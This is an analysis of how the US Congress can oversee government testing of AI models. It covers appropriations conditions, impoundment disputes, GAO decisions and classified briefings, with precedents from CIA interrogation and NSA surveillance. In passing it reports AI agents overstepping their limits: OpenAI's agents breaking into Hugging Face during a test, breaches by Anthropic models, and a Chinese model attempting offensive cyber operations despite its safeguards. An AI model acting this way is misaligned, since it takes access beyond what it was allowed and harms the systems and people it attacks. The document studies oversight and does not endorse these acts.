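The Senate's bill for fiscal 2027, S. 4615, comes closer to the subject by giving several jobs to the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which works on protecting AI systems. Section 704 would have the centre offer companies and academics a research test-bed for testing models before release. Section 701 would create a three-year pilot programme for the centre to share threat intelligence with leading AI developers. The test-bed could let some outsiders run their own tests, but the NSA would host them, and the committee's summary doesn't mention a right to publish the results.

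Section 710 comes closest, in the committee's summary, to requiring a report on dangerous test findings. The NSA Director would have to evaluate whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process identifies AI vulnerabilities well enough, then report to Congress. Officials use this process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a security flaw or keep it secret for the government's own use. The report would tell legislators something about how the government handles flaws, but the summary doesn't require the Director to list the flaws or the models that evaluators tested. Section 705 would require reports to the intelligence committees before an agency deploys AI in a novel way, but these would again cover the agencies' own use of AI.

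The Senate committee approved S. 4615 by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May, 13 days before Trump signed the order, so it couldn't have written the bill in response to the new process. The House committee voted in July, so its bill could have been a response. According to the committee's summary, the House bill would put the NSA's AI centre into law and expand its role, strengthen requirements for sharing information on AI threats and safety, and "significantly" increase funding for intelligence agencies' use of leading AI models. The summary doesn't give the amount or mention a duty to send the committees the benchmarking results.

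Neither bill has become law, so the negotiators could still add a requirement to deliver the results of the classified tests, and they could put that requirement in the public text.

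## What happens when the executive does not follow the conditions

Even if the negotiators put that requirement in the public text and the President signs the bill, officials still have to release the money, plan how to use it, and spend it. An administration that dislikes the requirement can obstruct it at any of these steps, and Congress may not find out for months.

### How the money reaches the agency

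Before an agency can spend its appropriation, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, has to apportion the money. This means releasing it in instalments, sometimes with footnotes that limit its use. Apportionment keeps agencies from running out of money before the year ends, but OMB can also use a footnote to stall a programme the White House dislikes. In the summer of 2019 it held up about $214 million of military aid to Ukraine this way. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded in January 2020 that the hold was illegal, four months after OMB had lifted it.

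Outsiders couldn't see those footnotes at the time. In March 2022 Congress ordered OMB to post every apportionment online within two business days, and it made the rule permanent that December. But officials have to produce classified documents only if the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee requests them, and a legislator who doesn't know that a footnote exists is unlikely to request it.

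Recent Commerce appropriations laws have given NIST and other agencies 45 days to send the appropriations committees a spending plan, which staff can compare with what Congress approved. The NSA sends its plans in classified form to the defence subcommittees and the intelligence committees. If CAISI paid the NSA to run tests, the legislators who follow CAISI's budget might see the payment but not what it was spent on.

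When plans change during the year, an agency may reprogram money, which means moving it from one purpose to another within the same account. The Commerce laws require 15 days' notice to the appropriations committees before an agency starts or ends a project, cuts one by 10%, or raises one by more than $500,000 or 10%, whichever is less. The rule also covers relocating staff and renaming offices, so CAISI's new name and the plan to move three of its officials to the White House may both have required notice.

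An agency can transfer money between accounts only if a law permits it. The Commerce Department can usually move up to 5% of an account with the same 15 days' notice, while the Pentagon's permission covers billions of dollars. In 2019 the Pentagon transferred $2.5 billion to help build a wall on the Mexican border. House committees rejected the first $1 billion, but the Pentagon went ahead. Its past practice of seeking their approval was only a custom, and since the *Chadha* ruling a committee's right to notice doesn't let it veto a transfer. Environmental groups sued, and the Supreme Court let construction continue because the groups probably had no right to enforce the limits on transfers.

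The executive can also impound money by delaying or refusing to spend it. A President who does this formally has to send both chambers a special message, but an official can hold money back without one by leaving jobs unfilled and contracts unsigned. If the programme is public, the applicants and contractors who lose out will probably complain to their representatives, but most people who know about a delay in a secret programme can't talk about it.

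### Who can enforce spending law

The purpose statute allows an agency to spend an appropriation only on the purposes Congress specified. The more narrowly Congress describes those purposes, the more the statute forbids. Money for "scientific research" could pay for a classified test as well as a published one.

The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated or OMB has apportioned. It often applies together with the purpose statute. If NIST used CAISI's money for something the law didn't allow, and had no other money for it, NIST would violate both. An official who knowingly and wilfully violates the Antideficiency Act risks two years in prison, though prosecutors appear never to have won a conviction. Usually the agency itself has to report the violation to the President and Congress.

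Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974, after President Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars that it had appropriated. A President may ask Congress to cancel money, and may hold it for 45 days of continuous session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not pass a bill cancelling the money in that time, the President must release it. The President may also delay spending within the year for a few practical reasons, such as savings, but not because of a policy disagreement. If the President withholds money unlawfully, the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports it to Congress and can sue after another 25 days of session. GAO has sued once, in 1975, and dropped the case when the administration released the money.

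| Means of enforcement | Who can act | How fast | Whether a court will hear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose statute | GAO; the agency's inspector general | Months | Only if someone with a direct injury also has a right to sue |
| Antideficiency Act | The agency reports itself; the Justice Department can prosecute | Often years | Yes, if the Justice Department prosecutes |
| Impoundment Control Act | Congress, by passing or refusing a bill; GAO, by reporting and suing | 45 days of session for Congress, 25 more for a GAO suit | GAO can sue; private groups probably can't sue to undo a cancellation |
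| GAO legal decision | GAO, often at a legislator's request | From four days to more than a year in recent cases | No; it is an opinion that the executive can reject |

Courts play a small part in enforcing the conditions. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), a law review article, describes appropriations law as allowing very broad grants of discretion to the executive and often being exempt from judicial review.

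### The foreign aid dispute

On 28 August 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The Impoundment Control Act allowed him to hold the money for 45 days, but the money would expire in 33. Budget staff call this a pocket rescission, and no President had tried one for nearly 50 years. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains that the timing reverses the effect of congressional inaction. If Congress does nothing early in the year, the President has to release the money, but if it does nothing in September, the money expires. Cato, a libertarian think tank, objected to this method even though it thought some of the spending was wasteful.

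Trump had frozen foreign aid on 20 January, his first day in office, and aid groups had been suing since February. In *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025), a federal appeals court threw out an order in their favour because they had no right to bring a claim under the Constitution. It then amended its opinion to leave room for claims that officials had broken a statute, according to Judge Amir Ali's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of 3 September. Ali ordered the administration to commit about $10.5 billion before the end of the month, including $4 billion of the money Trump wanted to cancel. The other $900 million he wanted to cancel, which was for the United Nations and other international bodies, was outside the lawsuit, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court allows US to cancel $4 billion in foreign aid funds* (2025).

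The Supreme Court suspended Ali's order for the $4 billion on 26 September 2025, in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition*. The majority thought the government had shown enough, at this early stage, to suggest that the Impoundment Control Act bars private groups from suing under the general law for challenging agency decisions. It also thought the harm to the President's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the groups. It described these views as preliminary.

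Justice Elena Kagan dissented with two colleagues. She argued that the Act did not abolish such claims, because its opening section disclaims any effect on "the claims or defenses of any party to litigation concerning any impoundment". She added that, by Congress's count, Nixon's opponents had brought more than 60 lawsuits before the Act passed, and that these had helped Congress win. Only a month earlier, the government had told the appeals court that private groups could still sue to enforce appropriations laws.

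Kagan's reading of the text seems stronger, but an interim order was enough to let the September deadline pass. The groups continued their lawsuit, and the government argued for its dismissal in *Defendants’ Reply in Support of the Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in February. According to AVAC, one of the groups that sued, Ali ruled in September 2026 that disputed money the government had failed to commit would not expire while he examined what had happened. The groups had also asked him to order the government to spend the money, but he had not ruled on that request as of 6 November.

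Other challengers have done better. In July 2026 a judge in Boston gave a group of states a final victory over grants that the administration had cancelled because they no longer matched its priorities (Larson, *States win suit over Trump administration termination of grants*). On 25 September a court in Oregon ruled for 22 states and the District of Columbia against Russell Vought, who runs OMB and is also acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, and Vought had refused to request any. According to the Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026), this was the third court to reject his position and the first to do so on constitutional grounds.

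These cases suggest that courts will sometimes enforce spending law. But the plaintiff states could point to lost grants or to an agency whose work they relied on. CAISI mostly pays its own staff to test models, so a similar plaintiff would be hard to find.

### The second cancellation, and GAO's findings

Trump tried another pocket rescission on 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended. The House had already recessed until after the elections. He proposed to cancel $810 million from 11 accounts, and OMB withheld the money through a new apportionment letter. About $567 million of it was for services to refugees, asylum recipients and other non-citizens, according to NEPM's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled* (2026).

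GAO responded in four days. Its letter, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, concluded that the President can't hold money past its expiry date unless Congress has cancelled the funding. Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reported that Vought dismissed the opinion at once and called GAO "hyper partisan". White House officials don't consider themselves bound by GAO, since it works for Congress. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, condemned the cancellation. GAO doesn't appear to have sued, and without a lawsuit its opinion was unlikely to have much practical effect.

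The second cancellation concerned domestic programmes, so a court couldn't rely as easily on harm to foreign affairs. A bill from Democratic Representative Brendan Boyle would change the deadline by requiring OMB to release money at least 90 days before it expires, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*.

GAO could answer in four days because the President had announced what he was doing. GAO takes much longer when an agency withholds money quietly. On 7 October 2026, it issued *Department of Health and Human Services*, a decision on grants from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. GAO found that the department had illegally withheld $78 million the year before, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds*. By then the agency had gone 18 months without issuing a new research grant and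 had lost most of its staff, whom the decision couldn't quickly replace.

A dispute at the Energy Department is closer to what might happen at CAISI, because the department redirected money as well as withholding it. Congress had provided $137 million for wind energy and $318 million for solar in fiscal 2025. The department's spending plan, made public in July 2025, gave wind $29.8 million and solar $41.9 million. The department later offered $146.5 million for geothermal energy, although Congress had provided only $118 million. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked GAO for a decision in July 2025 and again in February 2026, according to their press release, *GAO Investigation Requested by Murray, Kaptur Confirms Energy Department Illegally Steered Funding* (EIN Presswire).

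GAO decided that the department had to keep to the amounts Congress had set, and had to report an Antideficiency Act violation if it had spent more. The amounts were in a table in an explanatory statement, but they bound the department because the law referred to that table. The two legislators waited at least seven months for the decision, even though the evidence was a public document.

### The dispute over publishing apportionments

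In March 2025 Vought took down the website where OMB had to post its apportionments. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) challenged the removal in April, as did Protect Democracy, which later sued for the AI framework. The Justice Department argued in a letter that the law requiring publication interferes with the President's authority to keep privileged information from the public.

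The district judge disagreed. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued in July, found nothing unconstitutional about making the executive tell the public how it apportions "the public's money". An appeals court refused in August to suspend the ruling, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, and OMB had to restore the site while the appeal continued. CREW and Protect Democracy's *Appellees’ Brief* (2026), filed on 27 April, includes a section on OMB's "noncompliance" with the ruling. A week later, the senior Democrats on the two appropriations committees filed an *Amicus Brief* in support. The court doesn't appear to have decided the appeal yet.

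The two groups got further in court than Richardson, the taxpayer who wanted the CIA's accounts, because Congress had passed a law that entitled the public to the documents they wanted. They could claim an injury just because OMB had withheld those documents. Congress could make CAISI's duty to report enforceable in much the same way, by giving the public a legal right to the reports.

### The President's claim to a power not to spend

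The White House has argued that the 1974 law permits pocket rescissions because it doesn't expressly forbid them. Trump and Vought have also argued more broadly that the law itself is unconstitutional. On this view, an appropriation sets a maximum, and the President's executive power includes deciding whether to spend all of it. Supporters cite early practice. In 1803, for example, Thomas Jefferson did not spend $50,000 that Congress had provided for gunboats.

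The broad argument is more persuasive in defence and foreign policy, where the President has powers of his own. In the foreign aid case, the government complained that it would have to negotiate with other countries over spending it considered contrary to American interests. Kagan replied that this was "just the price" of a constitution that lets Congress make spending decisions.

Critics also point out that the Constitution requires the President to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and an order to spend money is a law. A President who could ignore it would in effect have a veto that Congress couldn't override. Jefferson's case is weak precedent for such a power, because the law let him build up to 15 gunboats but didn't require him to build any. In *Train v. City of New York* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that Nixon's administration had to make available all the money Congress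 had provided for sewage treatment, but the Court relied on the wording of that law and didn't settle the constitutional question.

The critics have the better argument about a domestic programme if the law says that officials "shall" spend the money. The answer is less clear for CAISI's tests, because a President could argue that a study of a Chinese model's ability to attack American networks is national security work, even though a civilian agency carried it out.

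### Whether Congress can cut more easily than it can build

These disputes suggest that Congress can shrink a testing unit more reliably than it can expand one. The unit gets at most the smaller of what Congress allows and what the executive is willing to spend. If the White House were willing to spend only $5 million on CAISI, raising its appropriation from $10 million to $20 million would add no tests, while cutting it to $2 million would eliminate $3 million of work.

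Congress can't always enforce a cut. The Energy Department offered more money for geothermal energy than Congress had provided, and parts of Total Information Awareness survived a ban by moving to another budget. An administration can get around a cut more easily when the work is classified, because fewer legislators can compare the appropriation with the spending. The difference between Congress's ability to cut programs and its ability to build them is therefore greatest for a public unit like CAISI and much smaller for the NSA's testing.

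The recent cases also involve programmes that the administration wanted to shrink. But it asked Congress for more money for CAISI, so it would be strange for it to refuse to spend a larger appropriation. It seems more likely to spend the money and keep the results to itself.

NIST's research money doesn't expire, so a President couldn't cancel it merely by waiting until 30 September. If Congress gave the money an expiry date to make a fence more threatening, it would also make a pocket rescission possible. A fence puts no pressure on a White House that would be happy to leave the money unspent, so Congress would do better to withhold money for something the White House wants.

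### Twenty million dollars for published evaluations

Suppose Congress passes a full-year appropriations law on 31 March 2027 that gives CAISI "not less than $20,000,000 for evaluations that the Center publishes". The money doesn't expire, and the White House doesn't want the evaluations published.

OMB might withhold the money through a footnote in the apportionment document. It would have 30 days to apportion the account and two business days to post the document, so legislators could read the footnote by 4 May. NIST's spending plan would be due in mid-May. If committee leaders then asked GAO for a decision, and GAO took as long as it did in the Energy Department case, they would get the decision in mid-December at the earliest. The money would still be available, but CAISI would have lost most of a year and any applicants who had taken other jobs.

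A delay within the Commerce Department would be harder to detect. OMB could release all $20 million, but managers at the department could still fail to approve any new staff. OMB's public spending reports cover whole accounts, and $20 million is about 2% of the $1 billion in the House bill for NIST's research. Unless someone at the centre told them, legislators might not notice the delay until officials defended the next year's budget request.

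Officials could instead redirect the money. Suppose NIST has $20 million for AI evaluation, spends half on published evaluations, and pays the NSA the other half to run classified ones. The apportionment would look normal, and the spending plan might list only $20 million for "AI evaluation". If NIST treated the NSA work as a new project, it would have to notify the appropriations committees 15 days in advance, but it could classify the details, so few members would read them. NIST might also claim that it hadn't changed the project at all and send no notice.

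If CAISI had planned 20 evaluations and published reports on only ten by the autumn, anyone could see the shortfall. But legislators couldn't tell from this whether the money had been spent on something else, since hiring problems or difficult tests could also cause a shortfall. To find out, they would need contracts and payment records, some of which would be secret.

If legislators did find out, whether NIST had broken the law would depend on the law's wording. Because "publishes" is in the law, using the money for secret tests would violate the purpose statute. NIST would have to cover the $10 million from other funds it could lawfully use for the tests, or report an Antideficiency Act violation. If Congress had put the word only in a committee report, NIST could probably spend the money on classified tests lawfully.

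Congress could respond in the next bill by withholding money from the Commerce Secretary's office until the conditions are met, but that bill might be months late. GAO could sue over money that officials withheld, though probably not over money they already spent on the wrong tests. One chamber might also try to sue. An appeals court let the House sue over border wall spending in 2020, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling after the dispute ended.

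Congress could also require CAISI by law to publish a report on each evaluation, except for any classified passages, within 60 days of finishing it. A group that didn't get a report could then sue for it, much as CREW and Protect Democracy did over the apportionments, without having to show that it had lost money. That would work reasonably well for unclassified tests that CAISI had finished. For the NSA's tests, a judge would probably be reluctant to order publication, and Congress would have to rely on what officials were willing to tell its members in private.

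## Closed hearings and classified briefings

Officials mostly tell Congress about secret work in closed sessions. These need no new law and can happen within days of an incident. But officials usually choose what to present, and members can rarely check it or repeat it outside.

### How a closed session works

Committee chairs normally call closed sessions, though agencies and companies also offer them. The rules of both chambers require a committee to vote before it closes a formal hearing to the public. A briefing requires no vote, the speakers don't usually take an oath, and there may be no transcript.

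Election makes members of Congress eligible to see classified information without applying for a security clearance, according to an Air Force instruction that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, but they still need a reason to see any particular secret. Under the same instruction, members of the defence committees can see the Pentagon's "special access programs", which have extra restrictions, except for a few extremely sensitive ones. Members of the intelligence committees can see only the ones that concern intelligence. If the Pentagon put the NSA's AI tests in such a programme and did not class it as intelligence, the intelligence committees could lose access to it.

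Closed sessions have much the same limits on phones and personal aides as reading the secret budget annex. Officials typically talk through slides or papers and take them away afterwards. Members may usually take notes, but these stay in the committee's safe. The committee's cleared staff normally attend, though officials sometimes insist on seeing members alone.

Every House member who wants to see classified information must swear not to disclose it without the House's permission. Senators take no such oath, but disclosure is punishable under Senate rules. Members can usually say that a session took place and give a general impression of it. In July 2023, defence and intelligence officials briefed about 70 senators on AI, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. That description from Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader,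 showed voters that he was worried without revealing what worried him.

An administration can also choose which lawmakers it briefs. In November 2025 the White House cited nine briefings on its strikes against suspected drug boats as proof of openness. OPB's *Rubio, Hegseth brief lawmakers on boat strikes as frustration grows* (2025) reported that many of the known briefings were limited in scope and given to small groups of Republicans. In June 2025 the administration cancelled a classified briefing on its strikes in Iran. Meeks, Himes and Smith, the senior Democrats on three House committees, said that briefing was already several days overdue.

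### What Congress can compel

| Means | Who can use it | What the recipient must do | After a refusal or a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Nothing, unless a statute requires an answer | The member can complain or write again |
| Briefing | Any member can ask; a committee or party leader usually arranges it | Nothing, unless a statute requires it | A lie can be a crime if the briefing is part of a committee's formal investigation |
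| Closed hearing under oath | A committee | Nothing, if the witness has only an invitation | A witness who knowingly lies about something important commits perjury |
| Subpoena | A committee, or its chair if the rules allow | Appear, or hand over the documents | The chamber can vote to hold the recipient in contempt, then turn to prosecutors or a court |

OpenAI's dealings with the Senate in 2026 illustrate the first three rows. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sam Altman, the chief executive, met individual senators later that month and said he had discussed the breach "a little bit", according to CNA's *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Homeland Security subcommittee, complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from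 its account. He sent 16 questions and told the company to supply records by 1 October, CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reported. He also invited Altman to an open hearing on 30 September. Hawley said Altman declined, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Altman could legally decline the invitation, but he would have needed a legal excuse to ignore a subpoena.

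Subpoenas work less well against the executive. The Justice Department has long refused to prosecute officials who withhold information on the President's instructions, which leaves Congress to sue or negotiate. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he didn't answer its questions until June 2021, after Trump had left office. A committee that subpoenaed the NSA's test results could face a similar wait, and companies would have replaced most of the models by then.

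### The duty to inform the intelligence committees

The two intelligence committees have a stronger claim to information than other committees. Under 50 U.S.C. 3091, the President must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that officials are still planning, though officials don't need the committees' approval to go ahead. The next section requires agency heads to hand over any material on intelligence activities, other than covert action, that either committee requests for its work. They must do so with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, and an unwilling agency can use that phrase to dispute a request. Neither section sets a penalty for failing to inform the committees.

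The law allows narrower notice for covert action, meaning operations that try to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. In extraordinary circumstances the President may tell only eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Since 2010 the President has had to give written reasons for limiting notice and provide the other committee members with a general description.

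In practice, administrations have used the eight-leader briefing, or something close to it, for other subjects. The White Rabbit Report's *The White Rabbit Digest (No. 13)* (2026), a newsletter relaying CNN, described one in November 2026 that covered the war in Iran and then a counterintelligence concern about the chip company Nvidia. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration told only a few congressional leaders that the NSA was monitoring some communications without warrants. In July 2003, after one of these briefings, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't evaluate the programme without consulting staff or a lawyer. He could do little more with the letter than lock a copy in the committee's vault. A leader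 told in such a briefing that an AI model had broken into a test network would have similar trouble judging whether the test was realistic.

### Whether the duty covers AI benchmarking

Measuring what a model can do is not covert action, because it isn't an attempt to influence events abroad. The law therefore doesn't specifically permit the President to tell only eight congressional leaders about the classified benchmarking set up in June 2026. But the intelligence committees have a right to hear about the benchmarking only if it is an intelligence activity, a term the statute doesn't fully define.

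The committees have the better argument about the NSA's share of the testing. Executive Order 12333, which has governed the intelligence agencies since 1981, defines intelligence activities as everything it authorizes those agencies to do. That includes both protecting secret government networks and intercepting communications, and testing whether a model can break into a network serves both purposes. As with section 504, officials could reply that the tests are cybersecurity work, especially since the tests are run under a different executive order and shared with civilian departments.

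That reply is more plausible for the other two participants. CISA, the cyber defence agency, is not part of the intelligence community. The Treasury has an intelligence office that is, and section 3091 covers "financial intelligence activities", but checking whether a model could attack a bank's computers is closer to protecting banks than to spying. The duty extends to any department involved in an intelligence activity, so a joint test with the NSA would probably be covered. If CISA tested a model alone, the intelligence committees might have to ask the Homeland Security committees for the results.

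Even if officials accept the duty to keep the committees fully informed, they can dispute what "fully" means. They might tell the committees once a year that the NSA has tested a dozen models and found "significant" abilities in three. A committee that wants the scores, the methods and the failed runs should ask for each of them, because agencies have to supply specific material on an intelligence activity when a committee requests it.

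No comparable statute helps the House Science Committee or the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversee CAISI. They can call the head of NIST to a hearing and subpoena unclassified evaluations, and no law bars them from receiving classified ones. But the Commerce Department can hand over only what it has, and the NSA may never have given the department the benchmarking results. These committees also have fewer cleared staff. The committees might learn more from CAISI's two former directors, who left in April and July and could testify about how the White House treated the centre's unclassified work.

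### Letters about the halt to publication

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June, about two weeks after the Wall Street Journal reported that CAISI had to stop publishing. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and supported its role. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and noted that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He asked the two White House directors, Cairncross and Kratsios, to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

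In his letter, Senator Ted Budd asked no questions, set no deadline and didn't request a briefing, so the White House could do nothing without openly refusing him. His office released the text four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). A polite letter from a member of the President's party can lead to a private conversation, but outsiders can't tell whether this one did.

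Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, sent Commerce Secretary Lutnick a letter on 13 August with four sets of questions and asked for answers by 1 September (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked for the justification for blocking CAISI's reports and removing its two directors, and whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Trump's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to do this testing and publish the findings "as appropriate", but according to Khanna it had stopped publishing such results.

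One of his questions was easy to dodge because in it he wrote that the White House had ousted both directors, though earlier in the same letter he had written that the second resigned. He also cited a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had posted in July. The assessment found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The halt therefore had at least one exception, for a foreign model whose results didn't embarrass an American company.

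The letters from Budd and Khanna hadn't restored normal publication by November, whatever answers the two got privately, and the White House also left specific questions about the centre unanswered that month, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Khanna couldn't issue a subpoena because he was in the minority.

A letter of 4 August suggests how little Congress knew about the new process. Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four other Democrats asked which officials evaluate models, by what standards, and whether independent experts could take part. They also complained that in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from two models. The company couldn't verify users' nationalities in real time, so it had to disable both models for everyone. The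 senators argued that the department had to keep Congress fully informed because Congress had delegated these export powers.

Senator Mark Warner and colleagues asked the Trump administration for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Warner is one of the eight congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence briefings, so he should be among the best-informed members of Congress. Asking for an unclassified answer makes sense whether nobody had told his committee who was doing the testing or he knew and wanted an answer he could repeat.

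Other members wrote about the incidents at the companies. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked the Treasury on 5 August how the government could oversee models that companies use internally but never release. He requested a staff-level briefing within 60 days, according to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). In a letter from Representative Casar's office, House members told Anthropic that Congress must hold hearings and fully investigate three breaches by its models. On 18 November, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds sent the head of the White House's AI task force their second letter in two months, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). They wanted better defensive tools and security standards for AI agents.

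### Briefings by the companies

Most of the closed sessions that became publicly known in 2026 featured AI companies. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic separately gave classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026), which cites Axios. The briefings covered the companies' newest models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from public release because it was so good at exploiting security flaws.

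On 13 May Anthropic showed members of the committee how Mythos finds and reasons through software vulnerabilities. An aide told GovExec (2026) that this was one of the first live demonstrations of its kind for Congress. The committee's top Democrat and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee were unable to attend, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, though staff were due to give one of the three a summary. Although the session was closed, Democrats were still asking for a classified briefing.

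A demonstration can convince a legislator that a model is powerful much faster than a table of scores. But Anthropic chose what to show, and a successful attack on one piece of software doesn't reveal how often the model fails or whether government testers would agree with the company about its limits.

Senator Bernie Sanders planned a private briefing for 16 September, where senators would hear for an hour from three outside experts, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Outside experts are less likely to defend an agency or a company, but they couldn't tell senators what the NSA had found in its classified tests.

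No government briefing for Congress on the August testing framework seems to have become public, though one may have taken place. The Senate Intelligence Committee's website lists many sessions only as "Closed Briefing: Intelligence Matters", which doesn't show whether the NSA presented its benchmarking results at any of them.

Democrats will be able to demand more in January, when they take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey joked on election night about how many subpoenas they would issue. Warner would ordinarily become chair of the Intelligence Committee, where he could call the NSA Director to a closed hearing and put him under oath. Even then, he would depend heavily on the NSA's description of its own tests, and Congress has had trouble with such descriptions before.

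### The CIA's briefings on interrogation

In August 2002 CIA interrogators at a secret prison waterboarded Abu Zubaydah, whom they believed to be a senior member of al-Qaeda. On 4 September CIA officers briefed Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi, the chair and senior Democrat of the House Intelligence Committee, about the agency's interrogation methods. The CIA didn't tell most members of the House and Senate intelligence committees about the programme until September 2006.

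The content of that first briefing became publicly disputed in 2009. Pelosi, by then Speaker of the House, said the officers had told her that they were not using waterboarding. Goss wrote that the members had understood what the CIA was doing. According to a CIA list of 40 briefings on the subject, officers had described to both members the techniques they had used on Abu Zubaydah. The agency's director, Leon Panetta, told his staff that its records showed the officers had been truthful. But when he sent Congress the list, he acknowledged that it relied on officers' notes and recollections, and that the committees would have to judge its accuracy.

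No transcript could settle what anyone had told Pelosi. The CIA had also made mistakes about its briefings of Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2002. When he asked for the dates, the agency gave him four, two in April and two in September of that year. Graham's detailed daily notebooks showed only one briefing, and the CIA accepted that he was right. This showed that the agency's records were too unreliable to settle the question about Pelosi, although Graham's notebooks couldn't settle it either.

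Jane Harman, who succeeded Pelosi on the committee, left a better record. After a briefing in February 2003, she wrote to the CIA's top lawyer to ask whether the President had approved the methods, and urged the agency not to destroy its videotapes of the interrogations. The lawyer's reply didn't directly answer her question, and CIA officers destroyed the tapes in 2005. Because Harman's letter was classified, she couldn't use it to alert the public, but it later proved that she had objected.

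These members relied on the agency for the facts, the legal advice and usually the only written account of the meeting. The Senate committee's later study of CIA documents found that officials had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information about the programme. The simplest precaution for an AI briefing would be a transcript that both sides keep. If the NSA said in March that a model couldn't attack a power station and the model did so in June, the committee could at least check what the NSA had claimed.

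### The NSA's telephone records

From 2006, a secret court allowed the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, under a section of the Patriot Act. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. Before Congress voted on renewing the law, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies prepared a short classified paper for members. In 2009 and 2011, they asked the intelligence committees to let every member of Congress read it.

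The Senate committee invited all senators to read the 2011 version. Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican, complained in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, that the House committee hadn't sent its colleagues an equivalent invitation. More than 80 members had joined the House since the earlier paper, and they voted on renewal in May 2011. The committee replied that its chairman had held classified briefings where any member could attend and ask questions.

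Amash thought such briefings were a poor substitute. He told a conference in 2013 that members had to guess what to ask, as in a game of twenty questions, and joked about asking whether the government had a talking bear. A member who doesn't know about a programme can't ask a precise question about it, and an official can answer a vague one truthfully without revealing anything. In this case, though, the agencies had offered the paper, and the committee that was supposed to pass the offer on failed to do so.

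Members who knew about the programme could not contradict false testimony about it in public without revealing the secret. In March 2013 Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", then added "not wittingly". Wyden, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, knew that the answer was false. His staff had sent Clapper the question a day earlier, and they asked Clapper's office afterwards to correct the answer. Clapper called it "clearly erroneous" that June, after Snowden's disclosures.

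The agency had also misunderstood its own system. In early 2009, officials told the secret court that the NSA had been automatically checking new phone records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the legal standard for a search. The NSA had described the process to the court incorrectly for years, and later explained that no single person there had fully understood how the system worked. If officials had briefed Congress during those years, they could have misinformed it without knowing it.

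A briefing on AI tests seems most likely to go wrong through an honest mistake. An official who reports that a model failed 50 attempts at a cyberattack may not know that the testers gave it faulty tools. Putting the official under oath wouldn't help, because perjury requires a deliberate lie. The committee would have to question the people who ran the test, preferably with its own adviser who could spot the mistake.

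### What an alarmed member can do

Suppose a senator on the Intelligence Committee hears in a closed session that a model already on public sale can disable a water company's controls. The senator can press the agency in a classified letter, tell the President, ask an inspector general to investigate, discuss it with the rest of the committee, or try to write a restriction into the next secret annex. If the water company hasn't fixed the problem, a private call from the committee's chair may be the fastest way to get the agency to warn the company.

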